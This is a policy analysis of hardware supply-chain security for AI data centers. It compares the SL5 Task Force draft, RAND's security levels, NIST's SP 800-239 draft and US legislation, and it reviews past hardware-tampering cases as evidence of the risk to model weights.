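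In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues found that existing accelerators fell short. Nvidia's Blackwell chips relied on a protected area of the server's main processor to isolate memory and verify code, and makers of commercial chips did not claim that their products resisted physical attack. The draft cites a 2024 research design for Ascend, Huawei's line of accelerators, in which the owner does not have to trust the main processor. Another chipmaker would have to adopt the idea, but using it would not require buying Huawei chips.

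If chipmakers deliver these features, the company will have to trust far fewer suppliers with its weights. A hostile management controller or network card could read only encrypted data, so the company could accept a somewhat less trusted server board without exposing the weights. The features would protect much less against sabotage, because the board could still shut the machine down.

They also leave the company more dependent on the accelerator's manufacturer, since the draft requires accelerators to accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. This stops an intruder who controls the server from installing their own firmware, but not a spy who has obtained the manufacturer's signing key.

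Control SR-9 in the catalog calls for a tamper protection program, which Thiergart and colleagues extend to every place in the accelerator where confidential data is unencrypted, including the computing cores. For example, a chip might erase its secrets when it detects an attack. A related control, SR-9(1), requires chip providers to use anti-tamper technology during design, manufacture and integration. Thiergart and colleagues argue that someone who changes the chip in the factory can install a back door that bypasses "all other security mechanisms". If so, this is one of the most important clauses in the draft, but they do not name a technology that would stop a foundry's own staff from making such a change. They leave the choice of mechanism to each company's risk assessment.

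### Checking what arrives

Under SR-5(2), the company tests a sample of the accelerators before accepting a delivery. Thiergart and colleagues specify three checks: that the rest of the server cannot read protected memory, that attestation produces valid proofs, and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. These checks go beyond SP 800-53, which has only a general duty to assess products before accepting or updating them. They test only whether the promised features work, so a chip with a dormant back door could pass all three. The draft also does not give a sample size, which affects the odds of finding a tampered unit.

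SR-10 requires physical inspection. SP 800-161 tells buyers to inspect critical components for evidence of tampering before use and periodically afterwards. Thiergart and colleagues add X-rays, materials analysis and electrical tests as examples of techniques. These can reveal changes that RAND's visual checks for drill holes and replaced cables would miss. But "critical" is not defined here, and the company decides how many units to inspect and how often.

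SR-11 is meant to keep out counterfeits. The catalog requires an anti-counterfeit policy, while SP 800-161 suggests lists of qualified bidders and manufacturers "where applicable and appropriate". Thiergart and colleagues drop that condition and tell companies to use such lists. They do not explain how a manufacturer qualifies, though they note that the government's Trusted Foundry program might help with some parts if officials cooperate. Such lists help buyers avoid fakes, but a genuine part from a listed factory can still contain an implant.

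Under SA-20, if the risk from every available supplier is unacceptable, the company must develop the component itself or commission a custom version. For this control, Thiergart and colleagues repeat NIST's advice on software from SP 800-161, which is to keep the source code, build scripts and tests so that someone else can maintain the product. That would work well for a management controller's firmware, but a company with all the files for a chip would still need a foundry to make another one. Custom development is realistic only for small parts. According to MATS, the team's plans include designing and building simple custom hardware "where necessary".

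### Why a company might prefer this approach

The best argument for the draft is that a company could start following it immediately. It could list its suppliers, look for shared components and add terms to its next purchase contract without needing a new law, a new laboratory or a contact at an intelligence agency. Some of this work would be useful even if nobody ever activated SL5. For example, an operator with a complete inventory would know within hours which machines contained a newly discovered firmware flaw.

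Security staff already know SP 800-53. Thiergart and colleagues chose it because high-security organizations commonly use it, and because an overlay shows those organizations exactly what they have to change. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, a separate review, also recommends building on a proven baseline until a standard for AI data centers exists.

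The draft bans no vendor or country outright, even though it assumes an attack by a leading state. AI data centers currently depend on parts from China, as IAPS points out, and on chips from Taiwan, so a strict national test would leave a company with little to install. In 2025 Thiergart argued for compensating controls because "we don't have time to onshore the supply chain." Under the draft, an American firmware maker would have to meet the same criteria as a Taiwanese chipmaker, which seems right given the flaws in AMI's firmware.

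Buyers can also use contracts to influence a product before it exists, whereas a recommendation can only help them choose among existing products. If several AI companies asked for the same accelerator features, a chipmaker would have a commercial reason to provide them.

### How much the clauses require

These advantages depend on companies applying the controls strictly, and the draft gives them a lot of freedom not to. A company could review a supplier's paperwork, test two accelerators out of 50,000, X-ray one server, conclude that a second source was not feasible, and still have grounds to claim it had followed the text. Another company could spend a hundred times as much on the same controls.

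Thiergart and colleagues require shielded racks that weaken radio emissions by 100 decibels, and response times of 5 or 15 minutes for intruder alarms, depending on how the site stores its secrets. They set no comparable figures for the supplier controls, perhaps partly because nobody knows what the right figures are. An engineer can measure how much signal escapes from a rack, but there is no similar measure of how well a supplier can resist a foreign intelligence service.

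The gaps may also shrink because the draft is a partial overlay, and the full version will build on existing federal baselines. These include FedRAMP High, the strictest of the civilian government's standards for cloud services. Cloudaware's *SR-6 Supplier Assessments and Reviews (M)(H)* reproduces the FedRAMP rule, which requires supplier reviews at least once a year and calls for vendors to follow a recognized security framework. FedRAMP's *Supply Chain Risk Management* also directs providers to document who has had custody of each device, including replacements. Adding these rules would set a minimum meant for ordinary government services rather than for a target that could justify a billion-dollar operation against it.

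More surprisingly, the draft omits SR-4, the SP 800-53 control for provenance, although another of its controls, SA-11, includes verifying where components came from. SP 800-161 says that organizations should document the provenance of systems and components throughout their lives. A federal baseline might not fill this gap. The U.S. Department of Education's *Supply Chain Risk Management* (2024) includes supplier assessment in the moderate and high baselines, but lists provenance as an overlay control that belongs to no baseline. Without a custody record, inspectors have little basis for choosing which deliveries to examine most closely.

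The draft lists two open questions under supply-chain security: how to test systems that screen incoming data for malicious content, and how to keep track of that screening when the company adds new types of data. Both concern data rather than hardware. Thiergart and colleagues treat outside data as a supply chain of its own, because poisoned training data can carry an attack much as a tampered chip can. Under machine security, they ask whether suitable accelerators will be available in time, but they don't ask how to qualify a manufacturer, how many units to inspect or what to do about a sole supplier. SP 800-161 doesn't answer those questions for an attacker of this class, since it is general guidance for organizations with many kinds of systems and risks.

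### The draft beside RAND's rule

RAND's 2024 report (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues) and the SL5 Task Force's proposal assume the same attacker but give the decision about suppliers to different people.

| | RAND's SL5 rule (2024) | SL5 Task Force draft (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who accepts a supplier | Reliable, well-informed sources recommend it, for example national security agencies | The AI company, using its own criteria |
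| Main evidence | Continuous vetting, plus the source-code audit required from SL4 | Supplier assessments, contract terms, sample tests and inspection |
| Harm considered | Theft of weights | Theft, corruption and disruption |
| Reach down the supply chain | Unclear | Contract terms for "relevant" subcontractors; research on suppliers up to five steps away |
| Hardware developed in-house | Needs no recommendation | An option when a critical part is too risky to buy |
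| Number of suppliers | A short list | Several where feasible; two makers of network encryptors |
| Requirements for accelerators | The same as for other hardware | Six security features, set before tape-out |
| Government help | Needed in practice | Useful but not required for hardware |

An agency may know that a foreign intelligence service has penetrated a supplier when the buyer has no way to find out. The buyer also has a reason to be lenient, since rejecting its only source of accelerators would stop its work. RAND's rule is stronger on both points. The task force's draft is stronger on the product itself, because a recommendation is little evidence of whether a particular chip can stop a compromised server from accessing its memory. But the draft does not explicitly require the audit of hardware source code that RAND introduced at SL4. A company could add one to its contracts if the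 chipmaker agreed.

A company could combine the two approaches if agencies were willing to advise, using their recommendations to fill its list of qualified manufacturers and then applying the draft's tests to each product. Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, would involve the government further. His *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program with hardware security as one of its five areas of work. Like the task force, he wants SL5 to be an option before anyone needs it.

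### A short list or many sources

Combining the approaches reveals a conflict that also exists within the draft. SR-11 requires the company to buy from qualified manufacturers, of which a strict system would have few, while SR-3(1) requires it to spread its purchases. Each new supplier is another organization that the company must vet and that a spy could join. But with a single supplier, one infiltration could reach everything. How the parts work together determines which danger is greater.

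Accelerators illustrate why a company should keep its list of suppliers short. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 10 percent chance of corrupting any given accelerator maker, independently of the others. A company that keeps its model on one maker's chips has a 10 percent risk of losing the weights this way. If it runs full copies on chips from two makers, the attacker needs to corrupt only one of them, and the risk rises to 19 percent. Even if the second maker were much safer than the first, using only its chips would be less risky than using both.

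For sabotage, the result is reversed. The attacker has a 10 percent chance of being able to stop all the company's accelerators if they come from one maker, but only a 1 percent chance if they come from two, because both makers must be corrupted. NIST notes that a buyer with a second source can also switch more quickly after a compromise. A company should therefore want few accelerator makers if it mainly fears theft, and several if it mainly fears disruption. The draft is meant to prevent both but contains no guidance on which to favor.

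Only a few companies make leading accelerators, and if two of them use the same foundry, a corrupt engineer there could affect both. A company that bought from both would have a second design team and a second set of firmware keys to worry about, but no added protection against the foundry. "Where feasible" will often mean using one accelerator maker, which is not a bad result for keeping the weights secret.

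Network encryptors scramble traffic before it leaves a building. The draft requires at least two in a row, from different manufacturers, on every link between facilities, following an NSA practice called the "Rule of Two". Data passes through both devices, so a spy who can undo the first maker's encryption still faces the second's. If the chance of corrupting each maker is again 10 percent, the chance of corrupting both is 1 percent. The draft sets a firm number for supplier diversity only here, where diversity helps most against theft.

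The calculation assumes that the two devices have nothing important in common. Thiergart and colleagues define different suppliers as different manufacturers, but devices from two manufacturers could contain the same processor or encryption software. A company would have to trace the parts inside each device to know whether the two were independent. Even then, Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether several encryptors can protect a long-distance link against the most capable states.

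Using two encryptors in a row also makes sabotage easier. If the devices block all traffic when they fail, as a secure design should, an attacker has a 19 percent chance of closing the link, because corrupting either maker is enough. Thiergart and colleagues list backup arrangements for such encryptors among their open questions. One solution would be to use three makers and install three parallel pairs, each combining a different two makers, so that the link stays open if any one maker's devices fail. An attacker would then have to corrupt at least two makers to stop the traffic, which lowers the chance of sabotage to 2.8 percent. But corrupting any two makers would also let the attacker read the traffic on one of the pairs, so the chance of theft would rise from 1 percent to 2.8 percent.

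## The US government's call for American hardware and new security standards

RAND and the SL5 Task Force leave the nationality of hardware open, but the US government favors American hardware. In July 2025, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) recommended that AI computing throughout the country run on American products. It also recommended new security standards for data centers that serve the military and intelligence agencies. NIST and Congress have worked on security rules since then, but neither NIST's draft nor the main statute defines an American product.

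### Two passages in the AI Action Plan

The passage on standards is about data centers for military and intelligence use. The White House expects agencies to use AI on some of their most sensitive data, including raw intelligence, so it concludes that these data centers must be "resistant to attacks by the most determined and capable nation-state actors", a standard close to RAND's description of OC5.

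The Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST, including NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), were to lead the work on the standards. CAISI tests advanced AI models. The White House wanted these bodies to work with industry and, where appropriate, with federally funded research centers, several of which RAND runs.

This passage has no rule about where hardware comes from. It also covers only the data centers where agencies deploy models, so on a strict reading it leaves out the commercial site where a company trained the model and still holds a copy. That scope fits the White House's stated aim of protecting government data, but it would do little to protect the weights, since a thief could steal the commercial copy instead.

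The plan discusses hardware separately, in a part about faster permits for data centers, chip factories and power plants. The White House recommends that the government "ensure that the domestic AI computing stack is built on American products". It also recommends that supporting infrastructure, such as energy and telecommunications, be free of "foreign adversary" information and communications technology, including software and relevant hardware. This passage covers both commercial and government data centers.

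The two kinds of equipment therefore face different tests. The Commerce Department's list of foreign adversaries includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but not Taiwan or South Korea. A Taiwanese network switch would be acceptable in the telephone network that serves a data center, but it might fail inside the AI cluster because it isn't American. The stricter test sensibly applies where the weights are, but buyers have fewer alternatives there.

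The law firm Latham & Watkins points out that the plan does not require federal agencies or private companies to take specific actions, so neither passage is binding. Companies must still obey existing federal bans on certain foreign vendors. The hardware passage is the vaguer of the two because it names no agency to carry it out and no method, such as an import rule or a condition on permits.

### The government's case

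The White House presents AI as a race for global dominance. In its view, whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. It therefore rejects any "adversarial technology that could undermine U.S. AI dominance" in the new infrastructure. It argues that bringing chip manufacturing back to the United States would strengthen the country's technological lead and protect its supply chains from disruption by foreign rivals. It also wants allies to build on American chips, models and applications.

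This case combines security with industrial policy, and the two can call for different rules. For example, a tariff on foreign servers might help American factories, but it would not lead to hardware inspections. Inspecting Taiwanese accelerators would improve security without creating jobs in American chip plants.

The best security argument for domestic suppliers is that location determines which government has legal power over them, though the White House leaves this mostly unstated. American authorities can inspect a factory in Texas, vet its staff and prosecute an employee who plants an implant. They have much less power over a factory abroad, and a company in China may be unable to refuse an order from Chinese intelligence.

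The argument is weaker for suppliers in friendly countries. Taiwan's government has no obvious reason to sabotage American data centers, so the main danger at a Taiwanese plant is that China has recruited someone who works there. China could also recruit an engineer in California. Moving the work to the United States would make such recruitment easier to investigate and punish but would not rule it out.

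### What counts as an American product

The White House does not define "American products". Existing law offers several definitions, including two that were not designed to prevent espionage. The Federal Trade Commission allows an unqualified "Made in USA" label only when all or virtually all of a product comes from the United States. The Buy American rules for federal purchases consider where a product is made and how much of its component cost is domestic, but they exempt commercial information technology.

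The rest of the plan suggests a much looser meaning. The White House refers to "our advanced semiconductors" as an American technology, but also says America must bring semiconductor manufacturing back to the US. These statements are consistent if a chip counts as American when an American company designs it, even if a Taiwanese foundry makes it. A strict definition would also conflict with the plan's main aim for infrastructure, building it quickly.

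WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's advice to developers, recommends finding out where companies design, manufacture, assemble, program, update and service critical equipment and its firmware, and who ultimately controls each vendor. The advice concerns power, cooling, control, security and network systems, but the same questions apply to servers, and each of these steps could happen in a different place for a single machine.

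The table applies four possible definitions to three pieces of equipment.

| What "American" could mean | Accelerator from a US designer, made and packaged in Taiwan | Server that a Taiwanese company assembles in Texas, using that accelerator | ASPEED management controller with AMI firmware |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier has its headquarters in the United States | Passes | Fails | Firmware passes, chip fails |
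| Final assembly takes place in the United States | Fails | Passes | Chip fails if judged separately from the server |
| Fabrication, packaging and assembly all take place in the United States | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Only people in the United States can write and sign firmware | Depends on the designer's staff and signing keys | Depends on several companies | Depends on AMI's staff and signing keys |

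The headquarters test would be easy to follow but would change very little, because American companies already design most of the accelerators that American AI companies use. It would keep out Huawei's chips, but workers at the foundry, the memory maker and the packaging plant would have the same opportunities to tamper as before.

Requiring every stage to take place in the United States would put all those workers under American law. But applying that requirement today would exclude most or all of the leading accelerators. Few companies would accept that exclusion, since the rule is meant to help them win a race.

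Requiring final assembly in the United States is more realistic and has some security value, because American inspectors could visit the server factory, where tampering takes far less skill than at a foundry. The requirement would not protect against processors altered before they reached the factory.

Of the four tests, only the firmware test deals with what happens after delivery. A supplier could sell an American-made server and later move its programmers or signing keys abroad, or accept a foreign owner. An origin rule for high-security data centers would therefore need to cover who controls updates for as long as the hardware is in use.

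### The July 2026 workshop and CAISI's framework

The White House gave the Pentagon a leading role in writing the standards, as Breaking Defense noted when the plan came out. NIST has done most of the public work, though the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies may be writing classified standards.

NIST held an online workshop on July 22 and 23, 2026. NIST's *Securing AI Data Center* describes the workshop as part of the agency's effort to develop standards and as a chance to hear what government, industry and academia need. The organizers came from NIST, including CAISI, and from the Pentagon's supercomputing program. An official from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence gave the opening remarks. The National Security Council is the only one of the four bodies the White House named that does not appear on the program.

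Rebecca McWhite of NIST and Siva Ilagovan of Tech Mahindra, an Indian technology company, led a separate 75-minute discussion session on the supply chain. It ran at the same time as the session on standards, so nobody could attend both in full. That was unfortunate, because the hardest question for the standards is what to require of suppliers.

At the workshop, Bennett Tomlinson of CAISI gave a talk called "AI Data Center Security Standard Framework". CAISI does not appear to have published the framework. It could become the most important federal document on the subject, but it is not yet clear whether its requirements will depend on a supplier's nationality or conduct, or focus on the supplier's products.

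### NIST's draft SP 800-239

Four days after the workshop, NIST published a draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (SP 800-239; Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), which Tomlinson wrote with Yang Guo of NIST's Computer Security Division. The draft cites the Action Plan's call for standards, but it analyzes threats and makes basic recommendations rather than setting a standard. It compares AI data centers with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance, and looks for threats that guidance misses.

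The draft of SP 800-239 covers only the computing environment, meaning the systems that run AI workloads, store data and control access. Guo and Tomlinson leave the building, its power and cooling controls, its staff and its supply chain to "a correlative initiative", for which they give no name or date. The draft does not identify which accelerators are safe for operators to buy.

Guo and Tomlinson nevertheless describe the hardware supply chain in alarming terms. They write that malicious actors, including nation-states, target servers, accelerators and network equipment to install back doors, steal intellectual property or enable sabotage. They blame intense demand for a "high-volume, concentrated, and poorly secured supply chain". Their evidence is thinner than this language suggests. They cite real software incidents, such as the malicious package that attackers slipped into the AI programming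 framework PyTorch in December 2022, but give no comparable example for hardware.

The draft covers firmware in more detail and ranks it among the most significant threats to AI data centers. This part is based partly on Nvidia's research, which found flaws in AMI's management firmware.

Guo and Tomlinson's main remedy is "zero trust", an approach in which every user and device must keep proving that it has permission to do what it is doing. They write that this prevents the theft of a model even if an attacker has compromised one component. That may be true of a stolen password, or of a network card that handles only encrypted data, but not of a back door in the accelerator, because the accelerator has to decrypt the weights to use them.

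The draft also recommends confidential computing and a hardware root of trust. Both depend on the chipmaker, but the draft gives no criteria for choosing one. Until NIST produces its separate supply-chain work, an operator could follow all the computing advice and still buy the most important part from an untrustworthy supplier.

One of the less obvious threats in the draft is silent data corruption, in which a processor produces a wrong answer without reporting an error. Guo and Tomlinson say that many defective chips pass today's manufacturing tests. If those tests miss accidental defects, they could presumably also miss one designed to stay hidden. The draft's remedies include screening hardware in use and checking results with software, which could also catch some sabotage, even if the operator never learned that the fault was deliberate.

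IAPS has urged much the same division of work, with NIST's Computer Security Division writing an AI data center standard with CAISI, the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security. IAPS also wants a map of Chinese components. SP 800-239 does not contain one, and the separate supply chain initiative would be the natural place for it.

Public comments on Guo and Tomlinson's draft closed on September 25, 2026, and NIST does not appear to have issued a revised version. Use of the document is voluntary, but the law firm Wiley Rein warns in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that the final text could end up in federal contracts. Federal contractors already have to implement NIST's SP 800-53, and some purchases also require SP 800-161. A company that sells to the government could therefore have to follow NIST's advice without any new law.

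The draft has much less authority over the facilities that the White House wanted to secure. By law, NIST's guidelines do not apply to national security systems unless the officials responsible for them approve. Most data centers that handle intelligence or direct military operations would count as national security systems. The agencies that run them could adopt SP 800-239, but so far it is more likely to affect a civilian agency's cloud provider.

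### What existing standards leave out

Guo and Tomlinson conclude that AI data centers lack established security standards of their own. The Foundation for American Innovation reached a similar conclusion in February 2026, after comparing widely used standards with the needs of a data center that one company owns and uses only to train leading AI models. The standards it reviewed included SP 800-53, the international standard ISO/IEC 27001, and SOC 2, an auditing scheme that many cloud companies follow.

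The review found the standards effective in the settings they were written for, but none were written for AI training. It also identified two hardware problems that make each other worse. Accelerators, network cards, switches and their firmware add to the equipment an operator has to trust. Because only a few companies make the specialized parts, the operator has little power to demand better security from them.

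This is a serious problem for the SL5 Task Force, whose approach depends on suppliers accepting contract terms. It is also an argument against a strict nationality rule. If a new rule excluded two of the three accelerator makers an operator could buy from, the third would know that its customer had no other supplier, and could more easily refuse an audit or delay fixing a flaw.

Until a new standard exists, the foundation recommends that operators start from the strictest SP 800-53 controls, vet their firmware providers, and isolate the network that connects the management controllers, limiting access to it as tightly as possible. Operators can take these steps without deciding which countries to trust.

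In the meantime, according to the review, companies either treat an AI site like an ordinary data center or invent their own controls. Some of those controls may be very good, but customers have no consistent way to compare one operator's supplier checks with another's. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, advised the government to attach existing federal standards to its assistance for the most advanced AI infrastructure (IFP, 2025). It cautioned that those standards do not fully protect against the most sophisticated attackers, and wanted the government to help operators directly with supply-chain security.

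### Section 1513 and defense contractors

Unlike the Action Plan, Congress can bind companies, and it has begun to do so for those that supply AI to the Pentagon. The main provision is *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the annual defense authorization act, which became law on December 18, 2025. It directs the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for AI systems that the department acquires, and then to write the framework's practices into contract rules. The section covers companies that develop, deploy, store or host such systems under an agreement with the department.

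The framework must address tampering, theft and supply-chain risks, including counterfeit parts. Its requirements must be proportional to the damage that theft or tampering would do to national security or foreign policy. For the most capable AI systems, which the best attackers are likely to want, the strictest tier must offer protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems". This tier comes closer to RAND's upper levels than anything in NIST's draft does.

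Section 1513 could also close a gap in the Action Plan. Congress includes model weights among the components it wants to protect, and it covers companies that develop and store a model as well as those that run it for the Pentagon. If the department applies this broadly, an AI company would have to protect the copy at its own commercial data center as well as the one that serves the military. The department could also read the section more narrowly, because Congress tells it to tailor its rules to the specific technology and task.

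The section's coverage of hardware is less certain. Congress refers to "all associated components" of an AI system, but the examples that follow are source code, weights, methods, data and testing software, so a contractor could argue that servers are outside the definition. The reference to counterfeit parts supports including servers, since that phrase normally means physical components. The department could settle the question by naming accelerators and their firmware in the framework.

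According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, the companion Section 1512 requires a security policy for all AI systems within the department, and that policy must also address counterfeit parts. A policy that addressed only counterfeits would not cover a back door in a genuine accelerator.

Section 1513 contains no nationality test for AI hardware, but other parts of the same act add domestic sourcing requirements for defense contractors and widen the bans on buying from foreign adversaries (King & Spalding, *FY 2026 NDAA*, 2026).

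Congress also directed the Secretary to weigh the security benefits of any requirement against any slowdown in AI development and deployment, which makes strict hardware rules hard to justify. A ban on accelerators from Taiwanese foundries would probably fail that test, because contractors would have very few other accelerators to run their models on. Checks on firmware and deliveries would be easier to justify.

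The department must, as far as feasible, build the framework on NIST's publications and on its own existing program for certifying contractors' cybersecurity. That program mainly covers how contractors protect government information on their own networks, so the drafters would have to look elsewhere for most of their rules on accelerators. NIST has not yet published its own work on the supply chain. In *CMMC for AI?*, Ferraro, Growley and colleagues (2026) call the section "an important first" and note that the framework will become part of the defense purchasing rules once the department has developed it.

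Congress set no deadline for the framework. It required only a progress update to the congressional defense committees within 180 days, by June 16, 2026. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has finished the framework. Section 1513 imposes no specific requirements on contractors until the Pentagon changes its purchasing rules or takes similar action.

### Conditions on federal and military land

The government can also influence commercial data centers by setting conditions when it offers them land. President Biden's January 2025 executive order on AI infrastructure would have required developers building AI data centers on federal sites to buy an "appropriate share" of American-made semiconductors. The order did not specify the size of that share. The requirement also concerned purchases rather than security, since a company could buy its share and fill the remaining racks with chips from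 other countries.

President Trump revoked that order in July 2025, when he signed a new one on faster permits for data centers. Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) lists the new order among three executive orders that accompanied the plan. The White House also recommended in the plan that agencies with large amounts of land identify sites for data centers. That recommendation comes directly before the one about American products, but neither is a condition of the other.

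The House of Representatives voted in July 2026 to add a restriction on hardware in commercial data centers on Pentagon land. Newsmax's *Army Warns House Bill Jeopardizes Data Center Plans* (2026) reports that the provision, from Representative Cory Mills, is in the House version of the fiscal 2027 defense authorization act. It would bar companies that lease the land from installing or operating equipment containing circuit boards, advanced semiconductors, chipsets and other components that the Pentagon considers a national security risk because of where they are manufactured.

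This is a much clearer origin test than the one in the Action Plan. It applies to individual components, so an American brand on the server would not be enough. It also covers equipment in operation, so replacement parts would have to comply. Its strictness would depend on which places the Pentagon judged risky. If that meant only China, a Taiwanese accelerator could still pass, but a server with a banned Chinese circuit board would not.

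The Army objected that the provision could endanger more than $1.3 billion in planned private investment. That figure is the value of the projects at risk, not an estimate of compliance costs, and the Army has an interest in keeping its tenants. Still, a new ban would have threatened little investment if the Army's existing terms already excluded these components. The objection therefore suggests that developers were planning to use equipment the ban might cover, or could not rule out doing so.

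Supporters of the ban can reply that a hidden radio or compromised network device in a data center on a military base could be used to spy on the base as well as the data center. That is a good reason for stricter rules on military land, but such rules do little to protect model weights, because a company could put the same equipment and model on private land across the road, where the provision would not apply.

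The House had also addressed the issue in its defense spending bill. *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan* (Picon, 2026) reports that language added to the bill in June requires scrutiny of data centers proposed for military installations. This gives officials more discretion than a ban on components would, and they could use it to ask a developer about its suppliers before signing a lease.

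Neither measure was law when the House passed the authorization bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had approved its version, but only the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved the Senate's. The two chambers still had to agree on a final text, so negotiators could keep the Mills provision, narrow it to fewer components or drop it.

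## How likely a hardware attack is and whether isolation would contain it

Rules about where hardware comes from are worth their cost only if tampered hardware is a realistic way to attack an AI data center. It may not be, because spies have easier ways to steal a model, and a tampered chip in an isolated building still needs some way to send the model out.

### The case for other priorities

A thief who wants a model's weights can start with a stolen password, an unpatched software flaw or a bribed employee, all of which are cheaper and quicker than altering a chip that someone else designed. These methods are also easier to direct at a particular target, because a spy at a factory may not know which customer will receive a given part.

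In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 report, called newly discovered software flaws the "bread and butter" of attacks. Nevo also described a Chinese regulation that requires any researcher or organization with a presence in China to report such flaws to the government, which passes them to its hacking units. If that is right, Chinese intelligence gets a steady supply of software flaws with very little effort and has less need to infiltrate a foundry.

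RAND's own scores support this argument. Of its 38 attack methods, 20 have the top score for an OC5 operation, and only three of those 20 are supply-chain attacks. A company with a perfectly secure supply chain would still face the other 17.

The price of a hardware attack deters a criminal gang much more than it deters a major intelligence agency. A capable state will use whichever route is still open, and tampering with hardware becomes more attractive by comparison once a company has secured its passwords and vetted its staff. An OC5 operation has enough money and time to attack through a factory and several other routes at once. RAND adds that states build their tools once and reuse them, so the next attack costs far less than the first.

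Both sides can be right, because they have different companies in mind. A company at SL2 will gain more from better passwords than from tracing the origin of its voltage regulators, while one aiming for SL5 eventually has to do both. RAND generally recommends implementing one level properly before paying for the next, but it makes an exception for companies that must climb several levels within a few years, which should start the slowest measures early, alongside the basic ones. Hardware purchases fit that exception because a company can change its password rules in a week but may keep its accelerators for years.

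### RAND's scores for supply-chain attacks

Nevo and colleagues provide the most detailed public estimates of these risks. They score the chance of a successful attack from 1 (up to 20 percent) to 5 (more than 80 percent), with each score covering a range of 20 percentage points.

| Method of attack | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain: services and equipment the company uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
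| Supply chain: outside code built into the company's own | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Supply chain: vendors with access to information | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Deliberate compromise of the machine-learning supply chain, including GPUs | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Deliberate back door in an access control system | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Use of exposed passwords or keys | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using an unknown software flaw | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
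| Bribing an insider | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Digital access to an air-gapped network | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

For OC4 attackers, compromising a company's services and equipment scores as high as using exposed passwords and higher than bribery. This doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that supply-chain attacks are exotic, because the category is very broad. It covers chat software, operating systems, printers and the wiring in the walls as well as GPUs. Five of RAND's ten examples are attacks on software or cloud services.

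The best known of these attacks is SolarWinds, in which intruders hid a back door in a software company's updates. According to Nevo, the back door reached 18,000 organizations, and the intruders then chose more than 200 of them for closer attention. An attack like that easily justifies a high score, but it is little evidence of how hard it would be to alter a processor.

RAND did not score hardware implants separately. Deliberate back doors in access control systems might be a closer comparison, since they also require influence over a product's design. They score only 2, even for OC5. The true score for an accelerator implant could be anywhere between 2 and the 5 given to supply-chain attacks in general.

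RAND also based the scores on a victim with only SL1 defenses and counted partial progress towards the weights as success. China's chance of stealing a model from an SL5 data center by tampering with its servers would therefore be lower than the 80 percent that a score of 5 indicates, but RAND does not estimate how much lower.

But each score is for a single operation, and RAND thinks the leading states can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year. If good defenses cut the chance of a successful hardware attack to 5 percent, ten independent attempts would still give the attacker a 40 percent chance of at least one success.

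### Four public cases

The public record is of limited use because the best-documented cases differ in important ways from an attack on an AI data center.

Crypto AG is the best-supported case. In 2020, the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF reported on an internal CIA history of the operation, and a Swiss parliamentary inquiry later supported the main findings. The CIA and German intelligence had secretly owned the Swiss company and weakened the encryption in its machines. RAND says this gave them classified information from dozens of countries over many decades. The case shows that a state can buy an entire supplier and keep the secret for a generation. Switzerland's reputation for neutrality probably helped to deceive the customers.

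However, Crypto AG's customers sent their encrypted messages out, so the agencies only had to intercept and decode them. A tampered GPU in an isolated data center would have no such traffic to exploit. The closest equivalent is a network encryptor on a link between two sites, where the SL5 Task Force already requires devices from two manufacturers.

The evidence for tampering during delivery comes from documents that Edward Snowden leaked. An NSA document from 2010, which journalists published in 2014, describes staff intercepting shipments of network equipment, adding implants and sending the packages on to the customers. Because the agency was describing its own work, the document is strong evidence that the practice existed, but it is weak evidence of how often it happened or how well it worked. RAND cites press reports that American agencies planned to place millions of implants, but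 that figure includes digital implants as well as physical ones.

AI servers also pass through warehouses and freight depots, so the method could apply to them. The manufacturer does not have to cooperate or even know. A rule that accepted only American brands would not protect against it, because the intercepted equipment reportedly included products from Cisco, an American company. But the NSA could easily reach the shipments it intercepted. A Chinese agency would need similar access to freight in the United States, or in a country where the servers are made or transferred between flights. Routers also normally connect to outside networks, which makes it much easier for an implant to send data back.

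The case closest to an attack on an AI server is also the least certain. In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese operatives had added tiny chips to server boards made for Supermicro, an American company, and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied it. American and British security agencies said they had no reason to doubt the denials from Apple and Amazon, and an outside firm hired by Supermicro found no malicious hardware on the boards it tested. Bloomberg stood by the story, but nobody has publicly produced an altered board.

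RAND seems right to describe these attacks only as alleged. Tests on a sample cannot clear every board, so the denials don't prove that nothing happened. But after eight years without a physical example, the story should carry very little weight in deciding how much to spend on trusted hardware. It describes something a state might attempt, but judging whether states succeed at it requires other evidence.

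Attackers exploited the flaw in AMI's management firmware that CISA listed in 2025, but nobody had tampered with the product. The attacks show that intruders are interested in the management controller. RAND gives a related example, in which a breach of the hardware maker Gigabyte led to the discovery of firmware flaws that put millions of servers at risk. A supplier that protects its own files poorly can therefore endanger its customers even if no spy gets into its factory.

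Both firmware cases are good reasons to audit firmware, whoever wrote it. Accelerator firmware may need audits most, since Nevo says that GPU firmware usually goes unaudited.

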